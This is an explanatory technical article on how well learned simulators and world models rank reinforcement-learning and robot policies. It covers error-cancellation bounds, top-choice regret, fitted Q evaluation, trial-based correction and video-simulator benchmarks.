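$$\big[J(A)-J(B)\big]-\big[\hat J(A)-\hat J(B)\big]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb E_{d^A}[b^A]-\mathbb E_{d^B}[b^B]\Big).$$

If A is better, the simulator misranks the two when the right-hand side is larger than the true gap, as in the misranking inequality.

Suppose A is worth 50 and B is worth 45, with $\gamma=0.9$, so that $1/(1-\gamma)=10$. The simulator's only mistake is to predict some rewards 1 point too low:

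| Where the reward is 1 too low | Score for A (true value 50) | Score for B (true value 45) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 40 | 35 | A |
| Only for what A does | 40 | 45 | B |
| On ice, where A spends 60% of its time and B 20% | 44 | 43 | A |
| On ice, where A spends 80% of its time and B 20% | 42 | 43 | B |

In the first row, every policy's score is 10 too low, so the simulator would rank any number of policies correctly. In the second, only A's score is 10 too low, so the order reverses. The last two rows use the same simulator, so whether it ranks two policies correctly also depends on which states those policies visit.

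Errors therefore cancel if they are the same everywhere, or if they vary but the two policies spend their time in the same places. Ariq and Ahmad combine the two cases in a bound. If both policies' one-step errors are close to a shared pattern $c$, within $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$, the error in the gap is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B+\text{range}(c)\times \text{TV}(d^A,d^B)}{1-\gamma}.$$

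TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two policies have the same occupancy and 1 when their occupancies don't overlap. In the third row, the pattern has a range of 1. If the policies differ only in their time on the ice, TV is 0.4 and the bound is 4, which equals the error in the gap. The bound suggests that versions of a policy saved during one training run should be easy to rank, and that policies from different algorithms should be harder.

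### Forty-five policies on two control tasks

Ariq and Ahmad tested this on cheetah-run and walker-walk, two standard tasks in which a simulated body runs or walks. For each task, they trained policies with three algorithms, three times each, and saved five versions from each run, which gave 45 policies per task. They fitted a simulator made of five neural networks to 500,000 recorded steps, apparently pooled from the same training runs. They then gave each policy 128 runs of 500 steps in the simulator and 50 in the actual environment. That environment is also a physics program, so the "real" trials in this study don't involve physical robots.

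Agreement, measured by Kendall's rank correlation (the share of policy pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order), was 0.962 on cheetah-run and 0.800 on walker-walk. The simulator therefore misordered about 19 of the 990 pairs on cheetah-run and 99 on walker-walk.

The two good rankings seem to have different causes. On cheetah-run, the simulator's scores ranged from 40.7 to 111.8 and the true values from 40.1 to 115.5, so there was little error to cancel. On walker-walk, the highest score was 136.5, while the best policy's true value was 171.0, but the errors mostly cancelled when two versions from the same training run were compared. The error in the gap between their scores was 11% of the sum of their separate errors, compared with 67% on cheetah-run.

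Walker-walk also fits the prediction about related policies. The simulator misordered 4.4% of policy pairs from the same run and 19.1% of pairs from runs with different random seeds. On cheetah-run, however, slightly more of the error cancelled between different runs than within one, so closely related policies don't always share errors.

### A good ranking with a bad first choice

A developer who deploys only one policy needs the top of the ranking to be right. Top-choice regret is the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the highest-scoring one.

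Two simulators can misorder the same number of policy pairs but lead to different regret. Suppose ten policies are worth 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Simulator 1 swaps 10 with 20, 30 with 40, 50 with 60, and 70 with 80. Simulator 2 scores every policy correctly except the one worth 60, which it scores at 105. Each gets 4 of the 45 pairs wrong, for a rank correlation of 0.82. A developer who picks the top-scoring policy gets the best one with Simulator 1, for a regret of 0, but gets the one worth 60 with Simulator 2, for a regret of 40. As *Adaptive Optimizers Can Get a Policy Ranking Wrong* (2026) points out, a wrongly ordered pair in a larger set need not affect the regret.

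A robot simulator tested in *PrimeSim* (2026) shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Across eight policies, its scores had a correlation of 0.91 with success rates in a physics simulator, but it underestimated the strongest policies most. The three best succeeded 79.0%, 82.0% and 85.0% of the time, and their scores were 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%. The best policy therefore came last of the three. (PrimeSim's own simulator ordered all eight correctly.)

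The policy with the highest score also tends to be one whose score is too high by chance, an effect decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. If the candidates are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, the winner's score is about 14 points too high on average with 8 candidates and 21 with 32. When the candidates differ in quality, a large enough error can rank a worse one first, and a larger pool gives this more chances to happen.

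Ariq and Ahmad drew 200 random pools of each size from their 45 policies. On walker-walk, the average normalised regret rose from 0.047 with pools of 8 to 0.083 with pools of 32. On cheetah-run, it fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001. The pools overlap and share one simulator, so the rise on walker-walk may not recur with another set of policies. The best candidate in a pool of 32 is also usually better than the best in a pool of 8, so the higher regret doesn't mean that the larger pool led to a worse policy.

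Trying several high-scoring policies in the real environment reduces the risk. *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (2022) defines *regret@k* by comparing the best policy overall with the best among the $k$ highest scorers. With Simulator 2, the two highest scorers include the policy worth 100, so trying both reduces the regret from 40 to 0. The best selection method may also depend on how many policies a team can try. In the experiments in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2022), even choosing at random could compete with established methods when the team could try only a few policies.

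### Fitted Q evaluation and real trials

Ariq and Ahmad compared their simulator with fitted Q evaluation, or FQE, a common way to score a policy from a log without simulating anything. FQE fits the kind of outcome model described earlier, $Q(s,a)$, which predicts total future reward under the target policy. It starts with $Q=0$ and repeatedly fits a new $Q$ to the targets

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')),$$

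one for each recorded step. In the investing game, the first round learns that level 3 pays 2. The second passes this value back to investing at level 2, and the fourth reaches the first investment at level 0. Errors can travel backwards in the same way.

They also tested two methods that use real trials. Successive halving ignores the simulator: it gives each candidate a few trials, drops the worse half, and continues with the rest. Their own method, RAVEL, starts from the simulator's scores and corrects them with real trials. The table gives the regret, apparently averaged over the pool sizes:

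| Method | Real trials | Regret, cheetah-run | Regret, walker-walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0 | 0.1888 | 0.1306 |
| Simulator alone | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0688 |
| Simulator with real trials | 16 | 0.0031 | 0.0322 |
| Real trials only | 16 | 0.0144 | 0.0362 |
| Simulator with real trials | 32 | 0.0031 | 0.0189 |
| Real trials only | 32 | 0.0048 | 0.0278 |
| Simulator with real trials | 64 | 0.0001 | 0.0183 |
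| Real trials only | 64 | 0.0014 | 0.0115 |

FQE did far worse than the simulator, although its results depend on tuning and the comparison covers only two tasks. On cheetah-run, the simulator alone beat 64 real trials, and adding just 16 trials to it made its choices slightly worse, presumably because the noise in the trials was larger than the errors they were meant to correct. On walker-walk, combining the two was best with 16 or 32 trials, but with 64, the trials alone would have been better. The researchers aimed to halve the number of real trials needed. They achieved no saving on cheetah-run and a ratio of 1.33 on walker-walk.

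### Why matched trials saved little

They had hoped to save trials by matching them. Each policy starts from the same position, once for real and once in the simulator, and the difference between the two results is the simulator's error for that policy. If a difficult starting position makes the simulator wrong by a similar amount for A and B, comparing their errors removes that shared part. When each error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the two have a correlation of $c$, the difference has a standard deviation of

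$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-c)}.$$

With $\sigma=20$, the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors is 28.3 if they are uncorrelated and 8.9 if their correlation is 0.9. A correlation of 0.9 would therefore cut the number of trials needed to a tenth. The measured correlations averaged only 0.007 on cheetah-run and 0.090 on walker-walk. Even at 0.090, the standard deviation falls only to 27.0, and in practice matching changed the spread by less than 3% on either task.

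The good rankings are consistent with this because they depend on a different kind of shared error. A simulator can score both A and B 10 points too low on average while its errors in any one run are unrelated. Averaging 128 simulated runs and 50 real ones leaves mostly the shared 10 points, while averaging a handful of trials leaves mostly the unrelated errors. These errors can be unrelated because two policies that start from the same position soon move differently and encounter different faults in the simulator. On walker-walk, the correlation fell from 0.164 to 0.024 as the policies' occupancies became less alike.

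RAVEL can also certify a choice, guaranteeing with high probability that no candidate is better. Even with 64 real trials, it certified only 13.2% of its choices on cheetah-run and none on walker-walk. The guarantees it gave were safe, but its method assumes so little about the data that the margins of error are very wide.

### Training inside the simulator

A developer may also train a policy on the simulator's predictions. The policy may then learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, as it might exploit a reward model's. Ariq and Ahmad trained ten policies per task for 500 more steps each inside the fixed simulator. Their real returns fell by an average of 22.4 on cheetah-run and 28.5 on walker-walk.

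The policies' simulated returns also fell, by 4.6 and 17.5, so the usual explanation, that they learned to earn undeserved simulated rewards, doesn't fit. The simulator failed to reproduce most of the drop in real returns on cheetah-run and some of it on walker-walk. In the most extreme example, a cheetah-run policy's return fell from 328.8 to 150.0 in the real environment but rose from 371.6 to 372.9 in the simulator. If the averages use the same scale, this policy accounts for about four fifths of the average loss on cheetah-run, so the typical loss there may have been small.

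Training in a learned simulator can also work. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trained a robot policy inside a video simulator and reports better results on real robot arms.

### Video simulators and physical robots

Simulators for robots often generate video. The simulator receives the current camera images and the robot's next movements and produces the images that would follow. The policy reacts to those images, and at the end a person or a vision-language model judges whether the robot completed the task.

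Google DeepMind's robotics team, in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), compared eight policies' results in a learned simulator with more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed robot. The simulated success rates were lower than the real ones but ranked the policies accurately. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) instead found slightly inflated scores on three of its four tasks, though simulated and real scores were still strongly correlated. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that two other simulators also made tasks look easier than they were.

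Many of these studies report mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this is the largest difference in true value between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, averaged over all policies. In the ten-policy example, the two simulators with equal rank correlations score 0.08 and 0.14, with values divided by 100. The simulator with the bad top choice gets the higher score, so the measure does penalise that error more, but much less than regret does.

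In *WorldEval*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested four policies in over 1,000 real trials. On three tasks, their simulator had an average correlation of 0.942 with real success and a rank violation of 0.044, compared with 0.411 and 0.261 for a conventional physics simulator. The result depended on how they fed the policy's actions into the video model. They used signals from inside each policy's own network. With one standard encoding of the actions instead, the correlation was −0.86, so better policies tended to score worse. The choice of simulator also matters. *BWM* (2026) scored the same five policies in six simulators, whose correlations with a physics simulator ranged from 0.48 to 0.99.

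A correct ranking is easier to get when the policies differ greatly. Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGym*, tested three policies on 17 robot tasks with ten trials each:

| Policy | Real success | Success in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |
| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |

The simulator puts the three policies in the right order, but the real difference between Octo and RT-1-X is 1.5 points with a standard error of about 4. The test therefore shows only that the simulator can distinguish OpenVLA from the other two. *RoboWorld* (2026) provides stronger evidence, reporting a rank correlation of 0.970 with a real-world leaderboard across eight policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, but its simulator replayed the actions each policy had taken in real sessions. To get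 those actions for a new policy, a developer would first have to run it on the robot, which removes much of the reason for using a simulator.

### Policies unlike those in the training data

Many of the good results come from policies close to the simulator's training data. Google DeepMind's eight policies were all variants of one model, and the scenes in the main test resembled those used to train both the policies and the simulator. Li and colleagues fed their simulator signals from the same policies they tested. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark with about half of its recorded data from versions of one policy family, GigaBrain. The test episodes are separate from the training episodes but come from the same sources.

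The first version of *WorldGym* (2025) includes a test with less familiar policies. Part of the simulator's training data came from OpenVLA, and the researchers also scored copies of OpenVLA with random noise added to their actions. A physics simulator supplied the true success rates:

| Policy | True success | Success in the learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average of four groups of tasks | 0.67 | 0.42 |
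| With a little noise | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| With more noise | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| With the most noise | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The learned simulator ranked the three noisy copies in the correct order, which the paper presents as a success. But it scored the first noisy copy above the original, which actually succeeded seven times as often. It underestimated the original, the familiar policy, by 0.25 and overestimated the unfamiliar noisy copy by 0.41. Because these errors were in opposite directions, their combined effect exceeded the true gap between the two policies. The noisy copy's score of 0.50 has a standard error of 0.15, so the reversal could be due to chance, but the overestimate is too large for chance to explain.

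*DreamTrue* (2026) describes one way such overestimates arise. A standard video simulator tended to show the robot completing the task after a grasp that had really failed, which raises weak policies' scores more than strong ones'. On the best-fit line through the paper's results, a policy that never succeeds would score about 9%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score 91%. Realistic images don't prevent this error. Ma and colleagues analysed 324,000 short simulated segments and found that a simulator's usefulness for evaluation depended mainly on how faithfully it followed the robot's actions over long runs, and less on how realistic its images looked.

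### Choosing among estimators

An analyst who uses FQE has to choose a network, a training length and other settings, and each combination gives a different $Q$. The analyst can't pick the one with the smallest error on held-out data, as they would in ordinary prediction, because a different policy produced the log, so it doesn't contain the target policy's returns, which $Q$ predicts.

One substitute, squaring the difference between each prediction and the next reward plus the next prediction, can favour a wrong candidate. Suppose a coin flip leads to a situation that gives a reward of either 10 or 0, after which the run ends. The correct predictions are 5 before the flip and 10 or 0 after it. The prediction of 5 always differs from the next one by 5, so the correct candidate has a squared error of 25 per run. A candidate that predicts 5, then 7.5 or 2.5, is off by 2.5 at each of the two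 steps. Its total squared error is 12.5, so it scores better even though two of its three predictions are wrong.

*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) describes a method that avoids squaring the errors. It multiplies each error by the difference between two candidates' predictions at that point and averages the products, so that errors due to chance cancel. In the coin-flip example, the correct candidate gets 0, while the products for the wrong one add up to 6.25 per run in magnitude. With more than two candidates, the method compares every pair and selects the candidate whose worst result, after subtracting a penalty, is smallest. It was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament, an earlier tournament method, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and about as accurate on a second benchmark.

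Each of these tournaments chooses the best estimate of one policy's value. To rank ten policies, the analyst would hold ten tournaments, and different settings might win for different policies. Each estimate could then be more accurate, but the ranking could be worse because the errors would have less in common.
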